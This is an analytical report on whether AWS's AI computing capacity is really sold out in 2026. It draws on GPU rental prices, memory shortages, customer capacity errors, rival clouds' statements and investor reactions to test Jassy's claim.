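In June 2025, AWS announced price cuts of up to 45% on some of its Nvidia servers, including for on-demand use. But ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that in January 2026 it raised its rates for Capacity Blocks, the short-term reservations, by about 15%. The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* reported a further rise of roughly 20% in July.

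The table shows how this changed the hourly rate for one H200. The p5e and p5en are AWS server types with eight H200s each. The first two columns come from TechStory and the last from AWS's price list.

| Server | Before January 2026 | After the January rise | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p5e, most regions | $4.33 | $4.98 | $5.97 |
| p5e, Northern California | $5.41 | $6.22 | $5.97 |
| p5en | $4.52 | $5.20 | $6.24 to $6.87 |

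In most regions, the two increases together raised the price of the p5e by 38%. In Northern California, where AWS had charged more, the price fell by 4% when AWS brought it into line with other regions. H100s also became more expensive, with the rate in Ohio rising by 32% between March 2025 and August 2026.

InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS had also scheduled a price review for April 2026. July's increase was the second of the year, so AWS evidently didn't raise prices in April, even though B200 rents had just set a record. Its reservation prices seem to lag the market by some months.

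AWS says it updates these prices "based on supply and demand", according to the Miami Herald. A seller with many idle machines would be unlikely to raise prices by 20%. But Amazon said the July increase affected only one way of buying and that it was committed to fixed prices for the alternatives, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s AWS raises prices on its EC2 Capacity Blocks GPU-reservation service* (2026). AWS's on-demand prices are therefore a poor measure of scarcity.

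### What one B200 earns

A year has 8,760 hours. If customers rent a B200 for 80% of them at $6.01, it brings in about $42,000.

ServeTheHome's price of $3.7 million for a GB200 rack, which contains 72 B200s, is about $51,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. IntuitionLabs cites estimates for the newer GB300 rack of $5.0 million to buy, $5.7 million including deployment, and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. If deploying the older rack also costs $0.7 million, that adds about $10,000 per chip, for a total of about $61,000. The midpoint of the running cost estimates is about $4,500 per chip per year.

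| Rent per hour | Revenue per year at 80% use | Left after running costs | Years to recover $61,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.01 (October) | $42,100 | $37,600 | 1.6 |
| $4.29 (January low) | $30,100 | $25,600 | 2.4 |
| $3.00 (invented) | $21,000 | $16,500 | 3.7 |

At October's rent, the owner recovers the cost well before the server wears out, and faster than the "little less than three years" that Jassy gives for Amazon's servers. The table leaves out interest and probably much of the cost of the building. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the full cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. That is about $100,000 per chip if each chip accounts for two kilowatts. At that cost, the owner would need 2.7 years to recover the money.

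A return like that should attract more builders, which should bring rents down. Rents can stay high only while something, such as a shortage of power or chips, keeps new supply from arriving fast enough.

### Scarce memory

Memory is one of those obstacles. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The server also needs ordinary memory. Manufacturers make both kinds from the same silicon wafers, so producing more HBM leaves less for everything else.

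The market research firm IDC found in late 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. Other buyers compete for the rest. A cloud provider that didn't reserve memory in advance may have to pay much more for its next servers or wait for them.

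Nvidia has told some of its largest customers that Blackwell systems and their Vera Rubin successors will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg report. The increase covers the whole system, including memory, storage and networking, and nobody has published how much of it is due to memory. Amazon also raised its 2026 spending plan to $220 billion in July because of memory prices.

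### Strong demand or expensive supply

Rental prices could be high because customers want more computing, or because new servers have become expensive or delayed. Jassy attributes the high prices to demand, but The Next Web linked AWS's July price increase to the memory shortage.

More expensive servers explain only a small part of the rise in rents. An extra 15% on a $51,000 chip is about $7,700, or 22 cents an hour over five years at 80% use, but the B200 index rose by $1.72 between January and October. The timing doesn't fit either. Tunguz (2026), in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, noted in August that the HBM used in current chips had become 20% more expensive while B200 rents stayed flat. AWS also raised its rates on H100s and H200s, many of which it must have bought before memory became so expensive.

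Expensive memory can still raise rents on old servers if it keeps competitors from building new ones, and late power connections have the same effect. A price index alone can't separate this from growing demand, but the amount of computing rented can help. If restricted supply were the only cause, customers would be renting less computing at higher prices. Instead, AWS's sales growth sped up to 39% while market rents rose, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Memory itself is scarce largely because AI companies are buying so much of it.

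### November and December 2026

The evidence became more mixed a month after the podcast. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden "overhang of supply". *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its large AI data centers, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Parekh also reported that Anthropic was handing back chips, and argued that US curbs on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad could free up more capacity.

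On December 3, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers said some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. AWS customers could have done the same without changing AWS's order book, because a server remains sold when the customer leaves it idle or rents it out.

By contrast, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that an implied rental price for the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 in the week to November 28, and that H100 and H200 rents also rose. The price of the B300, the newest of the four chips, fell to $10.85. The $9.52 is a different measure from Silicon Data's $6.01, so the gap between them should not be read as a 58% rise in six weeks.

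In a general glut, H100 prices should have fallen before B300 prices. The drop in prices for the newest chips looks more like the result of a sudden increase in Blackwell supply from a few sellers, although one week of data isn't enough to be sure. SpaceX's new price is also close to that B300 price, so its previous price may have been higher than customers would pay.

Aran Khanna of Archera said at AWS's annual conference in early December that buyers still had to make long commitments to get GPUs, according to *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026). Archera sells insurance on such commitments, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

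### Short rents and long contracts

Most computing is sold outside the short-term market. AWS sold its "big chunks" in private multi-year contracts, at prices that can be far below hourly rents. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what several companies earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. The last column converts those figures to dollars per chip-hour, assuming two kilowatts per chip and payment for every hour of the year.

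| Length | Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million | $9.13 |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million | over $4.57 |
| 5 years | Nvidia with IREN | $18.2 to $18.7 million | $4.16 to $4.27 |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | $13.5 million | $3.07 |
| 5 years | Microsoft with IREN | $9.7 million | $2.21 |

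OpenAI's $100 billion extension with AWS, at about $6 billion a year per gigawatt, comes to only $1.37 on the same basis. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's and may use less power. But Trainium makes up about half of AWS's backlog, and the B200 index doesn't cover it.

Long contracts may have lower prices because they include years when the chip will be old, rather than because buyers expect a glut. If the B200's rent started at $6.01 and fell by 30% a year, it would average $3.33 over five years, well within the range of the five-year contracts in the table. Some of those contracts may also have been signed when rents were lower.

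Over shorter periods, buyers have sometimes paid extra to be sure of getting chips. In April, Silicon Data found that some companies were willing to pay more than the current rate to secure chips for later (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the same month, compared trying to rent a GPU cluster to trying to buy drugs. SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it sees many of these deals but has a stake in the market.

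The high rental prices in October 2026 are good evidence that chips with the power to run them were scarce that year. They are much weaker evidence about 2028, when AWS expects to have twice the power it had at the end of 2025 and customers will be choosing among newer chips. In the autumn of 2025, new supply nearly eliminated the B200's price premium over the H200 within about two months.

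## Reports from AWS customers and from other cloud companies

Jassy was talking about large blocks of capacity, but InfoQ reported in November 2026 that engineers discussing his remarks had also found it hard to get ordinary EC2 instances on demand, which customers rent by the second. The engineers described similar limits at other cloud providers. Their accounts suggest that the shortage has spread beyond accelerators, but don't establish how often AWS turns customers away, because people who have no trouble rarely write about it.

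According to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*, published in August, AWS leaders told engineers in May to save capacity wherever they could so that EC2 would have enough for customers. That included servers with ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as AI chips. One engineer said getting CPU servers now took a few days instead of a few hours. Teams had deadlines for using less, and engineers were shutting down idle servers so that AWS could rent them out.

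AWS denies that anything has changed. It says it still meets "the overwhelming majority" of internal and external needs and has always asked its teams to be efficient. The report of longer waits comes from one anonymous engineer. A consultant who helps companies use AWS told The Information that he had seen no shortage of the CPU capacity that customers reserve by contract, but that spot instances had become harder to get in large numbers. Since AWS fills spot orders from idle servers, this suggests it has little spare capacity. 董 draws much the same conclusion in *Agentic AI新趋势*.

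AI is part of the reason that CPUs are scarce. AI agents write and run software, most of which runs on CPUs. Intel's chief executive said in April that AI inference used one CPU for every four GPUs, and in July its finance chief said the ratio was approaching one to one. Intel sells CPUs and so benefits from the claim that AI needs more of them, but AMD and Arm executives have said similar things. Memory and network equipment are scarce too. InfoQ reported that David Lee, a technology executive at Wells Fargo, compared the situation in January to the pandemic shortages.

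### Why AWS turns down a request

A customer who starts an on-demand server asks for a particular machine type in a particular region, and often a particular Availability Zone. AWS can therefore refuse the request while thousands of other servers are unused.

In spring 2026 a customer in Frankfurt kept getting a capacity error for a g6e.2xlarge, a server with one Nvidia L40S GPU, which the customer started only when there was work to do. In the resulting thread on AWS's question-and-answer site, *g6e.2xlarge InsufficientInstanceCapacity in eu-central-1*, one reply said that these machines were scarce across Europe and recommended Ireland. The customer answered that AWS didn't offer the machine there. Another reply explained that AWS has to find a GPU, eight virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory free in the same server, or at least the same rack.

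That requirement can leave GPUs unused even when customers want them. If ten servers have eight GPUs each and customers are using seven on every server, ten GPUs are free, but a customer who requests a machine with two GPUs gets an error. Smaller machines are easier to fit in, although the Frankfurt customer heard that even the smaller version was unreliable.

Large requests are also more likely to fail. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* suggests splitting a request for 15 servers into three requests for five, or 15 requests for one. If only 12 servers are free, the request for 15 can fail completely, while the three requests for five can get ten servers and the 15 requests for one can get all 12.

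A type of machine may also be unavailable in a region because AWS hasn't introduced it there. The M9g, which runs on the newest Graviton processor, reached Ireland, Singapore, Sydney and Tokyo only on September 3, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd instances are now available* (2026). Before then, a customer in Tokyo who tried to start one should have seen a different error, "Unsupported", which is unrelated to how many machines AWS has sold.

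Outages also cause temporary shortages. On March 1, 2026, one zone of AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates lost power, and customers rushed to the other zones. AWS's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) warned them to expect slower starts and to retry or pick another machine type. By contrast, when new servers in Tokyo failed to launch on the night of November 11, AWS (2026) blamed software interface errors and connection problems, mainly in one zone. Anyone using complaints about failed launches that week to measure shortages would have had to exclude the Tokyo failures.

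Customers also got capacity errors before the current shortage. By May 2024, a small company had posted *m1.small capacity issues in use1-az6*, about one zone in Northern Virginia. It had stopped some servers because AWS was retiring their hardware, and then couldn't start them again. The m1 is one of AWS's oldest machine types, and according to a reply in the Frankfurt thread, AWS reduces its stock of old types as demand moves to newer ones. An error on an old type may therefore be very weak evidence of a general shortage.

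### Workarounds

The simplest remedy is to wait a few minutes and try again. Customers can also let AWS choose the zone, or accept several machine types. A tool called EC2 Fleet tries the types on a customer's list in order until one is available. AWS recommends this flexibility to Graviton users in regions where few Graviton types are available. Flexibility about machine types suits web servers much better than AI models. The Frankfurt customer rejected it because the model needed a specific GPU and amount of memory.

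Advice about which zone has room is mostly useless. According to a reply in the Frankfurt thread, AWS shuffles zone names to spread customers out, so "eu-central-1a" can mean one data center for one customer and a different one for another. Another reply in the thread still recommended "eu-central-1b".

Customers can also reserve capacity, but they pay for it around the clock. For someone who needs a server four hours a day, a reservation costs six times as much as paying only for those hours at the same hourly rate. No one else can use the server for the other 20 hours. Keeping a server running for fear that it won't restart has the same effect. As more customers worry about being refused, they hold more capacity they aren't using, which leads to more refusals.

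The most powerful GPU servers may hardly be available to rent on demand. A user quoted by InfoQ in January said Capacity Blocks were "really the only way" to get them.

### Customers who went to Google

Some large customers gave up on AWS for part of their AI work. In the summer of 2025, Bedrock had "critical capacity constraints", according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained. ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?* names Epic Games and Thomson Reuters among the customers that turned to Google Cloud, and puts Amazon's lost revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Even $90 million would be less than 0.3% of AWS's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

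A few months earlier, in April 2025, customers complained that Bedrock's limits on requests were arbitrary and suspected that AWS lacked servers or was saving them for bigger clients. AWS publicly denied that the limits were a response to capacity constraints and said they ensured "fair access", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*. One enterprise customer said it had seen no constraints. The documents describe a later period, so they don't prove the denial false, but they are a reason to treat AWS's reassurances about capacity with some caution.

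The episode also suggests that AWS's shortage in 2025 was partly specific to AWS, since Google evidently had room for these customers when Bedrock didn't. But by April 2026, Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group was saying that "everything is sold out across the board", according to Network World's *AI demand is so high, AWS customers are trying to buy out* (2026). In the same article, Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said companies were trying to lock up capacity before their competitors did, and that those AWS couldn't serve might hedge with Microsoft or Google. Some of the demand at each cloud may therefore come from the same companies.

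### How this fits with Jassy's reserve

Jassy said AWS always leaves some capacity for on-demand customers and Bedrock. He didn't say this reserve would be large enough for everyone, or that it covers every machine type in every region. AWS could hold back plenty of servers worldwide and still have no L40S GPU available in Frankfurt at a given time.

Demand for the reserve can also rise even if the reserve doesn't shrink. A company that couldn't get a long contract for 2027 may rent on demand instead, and AWS's own teams compete for the same servers.

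AWS's claim to fulfill the "overwhelming majority" of requests is also compatible with steady complaints. If AWS fulfilled 99% of requests, a company that starts 100 servers a day would still be refused about one a day, and its engineers could reasonably tell a reporter that they have trouble getting capacity. The true rate could be much better or worse. If AWS published refusal rates by region and machine type, customers could check how much Jassy's reserve helps them.

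### Microsoft

Microsoft also said on its July 2026 earnings call that demand for its cloud, Azure, continued to exceed available capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, repeated this on October 28, five days after the podcast, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Azure's revenue in the September quarter rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion, while AWS grew 39% from a larger base.

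Microsoft's results after it found extra capacity are better evidence than the statements themselves. In the June quarter, its engineers got more out of the CPUs and GPUs it already had and brought some new capacity online early. Hood said Azure "quickly monetized" it. In the September quarter, engineers again freed up capacity, this time for Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, and Azure grew faster than the roughly 45% Hood had forecast. If Azure had already had plenty of unsold machines, freeing up more would have done little for sales. But some of the extra growth came from a June change in how Microsoft charges for its coding assistant, and from higher-than-expected prices for its better AI models in the September quarter.

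Late deliveries also delayed Microsoft's spending. In July it forecast capital expenditure of over $50 billion for the September quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion. Hood explained that some capacity from other companies would arrive later than planned, 凤凰网 reported. A year earlier, Microsoft couldn't plug in some of its chips because it lacked "warm shells", Nadella's term, as quoted by Tunguz, for buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

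In October 2025, Microsoft executives expected the capacity shortage to last until at least June 2026, according to *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025). Microsoft was still short of capacity in October 2026. AWS's internal target of 2027 has also slipped, so neither company's record justifies much confidence in a date for the shortage to end.

Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. It had been $678 billion in June, while AWS's backlog rose by $82 billion over the same three months. Weaker demand could explain Microsoft's flat figure, but so could a shortage of capacity, because a cloud company with little left to promise will sign fewer large contracts. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's includes office software and other subscriptions, and its contracts had an average of 2.3 years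 left in June, against 5.5 years for AWS's in March.

OpenAI is a large customer in both backlogs. Microsoft's June backlog was 84% higher than a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about $368 billion. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog grew by only 25%. Other customers therefore accounted for at most about $461 billion in June, even if OpenAI had made up none of the earlier total. That leaves at least $217 billion, or about a third, from OpenAI. OpenAI has also committed to spend $138 billion with AWS. If it ran short of money, both clouds would suddenly have capacity to sell.

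Still, customers other than the labs accounted for all of the growth in Microsoft's backlog during the June quarter and nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June. That revenue includes office software, so the labs' share of Azure's computing must be higher than 10%.

### Google, Oracle and CoreWeave

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2026 that capacity was his top worry, and listed power, land and the supply chain as constraints. Google also has to divide its computing between cloud customers, its AI lab and its consumer products. The Information reported that Google set up a council of senior executives in 2025 to do this, and that the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer left the lab in 2026 because he was frustrated with his access to computing. Google could have earned money from any computing it denied its own researchers, so their complaints are more convincing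 evidence of a shortage than Pichai's remark.

Oracle described a shortage even earlier, in March 2025, when its chief executive, Safra Catz, said the company was "waving off customers or scheduling them out into the future", as Tunguz quotes her. Her statement shows how long the shortage has lasted, but it is too old to describe Oracle's capacity in late 2026.

CoreWeave's prices are more informative than a general statement about demand. Customers pay roughly twice as much per megawatt for its short contracts as for IREN's three-year ones, which they wouldn't do if they could easily find the same chips elsewhere.

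Like Amazon, all these companies benefit if investors and customers believe that computing is scarce. Their accounts are also not fully independent, because the companies buy from the same chip and memory makers and sell to some of the same labs. But the accounts make it unlikely that AWS's own bad planning is the main cause of its shortage. If it were, Microsoft should have been able to take AWS's frustrated customers without running short itself.

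### Unused capacity

Much of the spare computing capacity belongs to customers who have already paid for it. Stevens (2026) reports in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* that Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps said at AWS's conference in December that customers often leave capacity unused even while the shortage stops them from expanding. ScaleOps sells software that fixes this, so it has a reason to play up the waste.

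The mechanism he describes is plausible. One customer's AI agents went from using no CPUs to using 42 in under a minute, then went idle again. If such a workload is busy for ten minutes of every hour and the customer reserves enough CPUs for the peak, it uses 7 of its 42 CPUs on average, or 17%. AWS recommends a smaller machine when a customer uses less than 40% of a server's processor and memory over four weeks.

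Better use of these machines could relieve the shortage without new data centers. If customers raised their average use from 40% to 50%, the same servers would do 25% more work. But nobody can run every server close to its limit, because workloads peak at different times and spare capacity keeps applications from failing.

When OpenAI, a customer AWS especially wanted, signed its first AWS contract in 2025, it got some Nvidia servers right away. Stratechery wondered whether AWS had unused machines, but thought it more likely that AWS was bringing new capacity online and giving OpenAI priority over other customers. A company that AWS turned away that autumn might have lost capacity to OpenAI.

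The unsold Nvidia servers that The Information described in late November 2026 are better evidence of real spare capacity, since a seller had them available. They could help an AI company that wants a large cluster of newer chips and is willing to use a cloud other than AWS, but not the Frankfurt customer, who needs one L40S for a few hours at a time.

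## How analysts and investors read the claim

Amazon's shareholders want to know what they will earn on the $220 billion that Amazon is spending in 2026, which depends only partly on whether its capacity is sold out. AI shares fell heavily in the six weeks after the podcast, but mostly for reasons unrelated to Jassy's remarks.

### The days around the podcast

Investors were already nervous before the podcast came out on October 23. The day before, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6%, and Meta's shares lost about 7% even though its revenue had grown by 26% and beaten forecasts. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) quotes Paul Nolte, a strategist at the wealth manager Murphy & Sylvest, who said investors were starting to see "some holes in the AI story".

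The Nasdaq fell another 0.2% on October 23. In The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026), Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the fund manager Man Group, said companies might invest less in AI data centers in 2027 than forecasters had projected. One radio station posted Reuters' story about Jassy's remarks two hours after the market closed that Friday, so some investors may not have heard about them until the weekend.

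Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, the next trading day. The filing revealed soaring revenue and briefly cheered investors, according to Lang and Uberti (2026) in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. If Amazon's shares rose that Monday, the filing could explain the rise as easily as the podcast.

Amazon's share price did not make a lasting jump. *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell* (Jadeja, 2026) gives a price of $252.07 in late November, up 1.64% in a month, which puts the shares at about $248 around the time of the podcast. A small reaction makes sense because Jassy had already told investors in July that customers had reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity.

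### The results of October 29

Six days after the podcast, Amazon reported AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years, but the company's overall results were slightly below analysts' forecasts. The forecasts in the table come from *Amazon's stock drops* (MarketWatch, 2026).

| | Analysts' forecast | Amazon's result or outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $202.2 billion | $201.9 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.97 | $1.89 |
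| AWS growth | 38% | 39.3% |
| Advertising growth | 18% | 12% |
| Fourth-quarter revenue | $244.2 billion | $240 billion to $247 billion |

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called the results "mostly weak". He said AWS had beaten the consensus but that big investors had expected growth of more than 40%.

AWS fell short of 40% growth by about $230 million in revenue. At the roughly $6 billion a year per gigawatt that OpenAI's contract implies, AWS would earn that much from 150 megawatts running for the whole quarter. It added that much power every two weeks in 2025. If AWS is sold out, its revenue in any quarter depends on how fast it connects new capacity. Executives said on the October call that those additions are naturally uneven, so a miss this small is not evidence of weak demand.

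The bigger disappointments were advertising growth and the profit outlook. Amazon blamed the advertising slowdown largely on Prime Day, its annual sale, which moved from the third quarter to the second. D'Innocenzio reports that total sales would have grown about four percentage points faster without the move. But the sale was over by July, so analysts should have allowed for most of that effect in their October forecasts. Amazon's outlook for fourth-quarter operating profit was also below forecasts, according to Nusca (2026) in *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth*.

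Investors could estimate Amazon's cash flow from its spending plan. Amazon had spent about $96 billion in the first half of the year, which left $124 billion for the second half, or $62 billion a quarter. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter. Without the extra $14 billion, free cash flow over twelve months would have been about −$28 billion instead of −$42 billion. Amazon kept its full-year plan, so part of the surprise may have come from the timing of the spending.

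Amazon's purchases of property and equipment totaled $210.7 billion over the previous year. AP's widely printed *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens and drowns out strength elsewhere* (2026) puts them at $94.8 billion, which is the increase in purchases rather than the total.

### A 7% fall that mostly disappeared

Amazon's shares initially fell 5% in after-hours trading, Nusca reports. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) puts the fall at more than 7%. Relatively few shares change hands in the evening, so prices can swing widely. Shortly after the market opened the next morning, the loss had narrowed to 4.4%.

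Amazon closed only 1.41% lower on October 30, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.86% that day and technology companies in the S&P 500 lost 4.24%, so Amazon did better than most of its usual peers. The 7% fall in its shares lasted less than a day, which makes it weak evidence of how investors judged AWS.

Yildirim (2026), in *Amazon's $42.4 Billion Cash Burn Delivers Final Blow In a Rough Week*, points out that Microsoft was the only one of the four largest AI spenders with positive free cash flow, and the only one whose shares rose after its results. That suggests investors were punishing companies for burning cash. But four companies are a small sample, and the share price falls don't closely match the cash outflows. Alphabet's shares fell 12% after it reported a $9 billion outflow, while Amazon's closed down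 1.4% despite a far larger outflow over twelve months. Alphabet also had slower growth in search advertising, a problem Amazon didn't share.

### The sell-off in November and December

AI shares had their worst day on November 5. Two days earlier, Democrats had won the US midterm elections and voters had "overwhelmingly rejected data centers", according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Reuters also reported, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), that investors worried about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. Nvidia fell 9% during the day and CoreWeave 12%. The Nasdaq closed down 5.5%, The Next Web reported.

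An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). U.S. stocks fell again on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq was then about 7% below its close on the day of the podcast.

Amazon's shares held up much better than the chipmakers', at least until late November. If companies build fewer data centers, Nvidia loses sales almost immediately, while Amazon keeps earning revenue from the ones it already has. Amazon also has a large retail business that doesn't depend on AI.

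The sell-off could raise or lower demand for AWS's capacity. If lenders charge CoreWeave and IREN more, those companies will build less, and customers will have fewer alternatives to AWS. But the AI labs also need investors' money to pay for their computing, and if they can't raise it, AWS will have more capacity left to sell.

### What a share price can show

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn over many years. A shortage of computing capacity can raise those profits, but the price also depends on many other things. AWS earned 63% of Amazon's operating profit in the third quarter, so more than a third came from other businesses.

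Interest rates also affect what AWS's future income is worth today. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was almost 5% in late October, and Federal Reserve officials were talking about raising rates. If $100 arrives in five years, it is worth $78 today at an interest rate of 5% and $75 at 6%. A rise of one percentage point would cut the present value of that income by almost 5%, even if every AWS customer paid in full and on time.

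A share price can even fall because computing is about to become scarcer. After the elections, UBS analysts estimated that possible construction pauses put about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk. If a cloud company planned to add 6 gigawatts that year and had already sold 3, losing 30% of the planned additions would leave it with 4.2 gigawatts and raise the share sold from 50% to 71% without a single new customer. The amount sold for 2028 would go from "a good chunk" to nearly "largely sold out", but shareholders would be worse off because the company would have less capacity to rent out.

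The UBS figure covers the whole country, and these gigawatt figures are invented. But the same could happen to AWS, so neither the fall on November 5 nor Amazon's relative steadiness helps much in checking Jassy's claim.

### The case that bookings justify the spending

Jassy argues that Amazon can afford to build because customers have already committed to the capacity. On the October call, an analyst asked how AWS could reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. Jassy cited customers' large advance orders for computing, businesses still being early in their use of AI, and new uses such as agents. He also said that Amazon was recovering its investment faster than before, and that short-term capacity on older Trainium chips was selling at a premium.

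AWS has a run rate of $184 billion, and would reach $1 trillion in five years if it grew by 40% a year, or in ten years if it grew by 18%. The $578 billion in signed contracts supports only the early part of that growth, because most of the customers for the 2030s haven't signed anything yet.

Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst on Jefferies' trading desk, called Amazon's overall fourth-quarter projections "light" but its AWS forecast for 2027 and 2028 "a bright spot". He said cloud companies almost never give multi-year outlooks. He also thought growth could exceed 40% if Amazon includes sales of Trainium to outside customers.

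He has a point about how unusual the forecast is. Outsiders can compare AWS's revenue with a 40% target, even though they can't check whether capacity is "largely sold out". Still, AWS's signed contracts may cover less than half of its 2027 revenue, so the forecast also depends on demand from customers who haven't made long commitments.

Most analysts still recommended the shares a month later. Jadeja counts 59 ratings of "buy" or "strong buy", two of "hold" and none of "sell", with an average price target of $326.51, about 30% above the share price at the time. IT-Times' *Amazon im Fokus* (2026) reports that leading analysts adjusted their targets after the results and remained optimistic.

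Those 59 ratings provide only limited support for Jassy's claim. Bank analysts rarely tell clients to sell a company as large as Amazon, and they all rely on the same backlog figures and the same executives. An analyst can also recommend Amazon because its retail margins are attractive or its shares look cheap, without having a view on AWS's capacity in 2028.

### Real demand and an uncertain return

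Other analysts and investors accept that AWS can sell all the capacity it builds but doubt that the capacity will earn enough. Nusca's newsletter takes this view, saying the results showed that the need for AI computing remains as high as ever, "and so does the spending".

Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs, remarked on the high rents for old chips in an internal report of October 16. He considered the scarcity of usable computing undeniable but thought too much capital was chasing too little powered computing. He expected prices of AI investments to adjust, sometimes gradually and sometimes violently, and warned that this could become a risk to the whole financial system, 华尔街见闻 reported.

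Both can be true because scarcity also raises what Amazon pays. At Jassy's break-even time of about three years, $100 of servers brings in about $33 a year. Nvidia plans to charge over 15% more for its systems from early 2027. If Amazon pays $115 for the same servers and customers pay the same rent, the annual return falls from 33% to 29% and Amazon needs about half a year longer to recover its money. It could avoid this by raising prices for new customers, but it has already sold most of its large blocks of capacity for 2027. Amazon's shareholders will bear the higher costs unless those contracts pass them on to customers.

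Privorotsky thought scarcity was good for companies that already own computing capacity. Amazon owns more than anyone, so his report is partly favorable to Amazon. Its existing machines have become more valuable, although its new ones may earn a lower return.

Amazon's own comments support some of this doubt. On the October call, executives said that AI is less profitable than AWS's older services and that rising component prices will put pressure on margins. Jassy had said in his opening remarks that AI margins were improving quickly and were better than those of AWS's core services at the same age. That is encouraging, but the core services developed when memory was plentiful and a new data center could usually get electricity.

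Hooper's remark about a smaller build-out also fits this view. If investors decide the return is too low, companies may build less even while customers are still waiting for capacity. Amazon, however, plans to increase its spending significantly in 2027.

### Whether the labs can keep raising money

A more serious doubt is whether the customers behind the bookings can pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly two-fifths of AWS's backlog, and Amazon is helping to finance both. If they had to pay from their own revenue alone, they might not be able to honor commitments of this size, and AWS could have to find new customers for capacity it had counted as sold.

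The credit market is a better measure of this worry than the stock market, because lenders care mainly about whether a borrower will pay. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record on November 5. CoreWeave rents chips to AI companies, so some of that cost probably reflects doubts about its customers. But CoreWeave, unlike Amazon, has also borrowed heavily for its size, so the record can't be applied directly to AWS's contracts. Lang and Uberti write that signs of trouble in the AI boom had been appearing for months around smaller companies "drowning in debt", and that each time the largest companies' profits had reassured investors.

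Anthropic's filing is the best evidence against this worry. Its revenue is soaring, so more of its payments to AWS can come from its own customers, and a stock market listing would let it raise money from investors other than Amazon and Google. OpenAI could also still attract investors. The Straits Times reported in a headline that OpenAI's funding talks were close to completion at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

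A listing brings a different risk, though, because how much a company can raise by selling shares depends on the market. AI shares kept falling after Anthropic filed, and a slump could make it harder for the labs to raise money just when AWS is switching on the capacity they ordered.

### Late power and the warehoused racks

AWS may also deliver capacity late because, as Bernstein's analysts noted, power, cooling, construction and servers are rarely all ready when needed. A late site delays revenue even when the customer has already signed, which makes 40% growth harder to reach.

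A late chip has the same effect. If Morgan Stanley was right to cut its forecast of Trainium3 supply for 2027 by 16%, AWS will have fewer chips to rent out that year than the bank first expected. Customers who need computing capacity by a fixed date may then go elsewhere, as Matt Kimball of Moor Insights & Strategy suggested in April. Microsoft and Google were also short of capacity, which probably limited how much business AWS lost.

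Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned whether there was enough demand for the Nvidia racks in Amazon's warehouses. The question is reasonable for any company with billions of dollars of unused equipment, because goods often pile up when customers stop buying.

However, the racks were reportedly waiting for electricity. If AWS lacked customers, it would more likely have powered servers sitting idle, and its growth and profit margin make that unlikely on a large scale. Rental prices for Nvidia's chips were also close to a record when the story came out.

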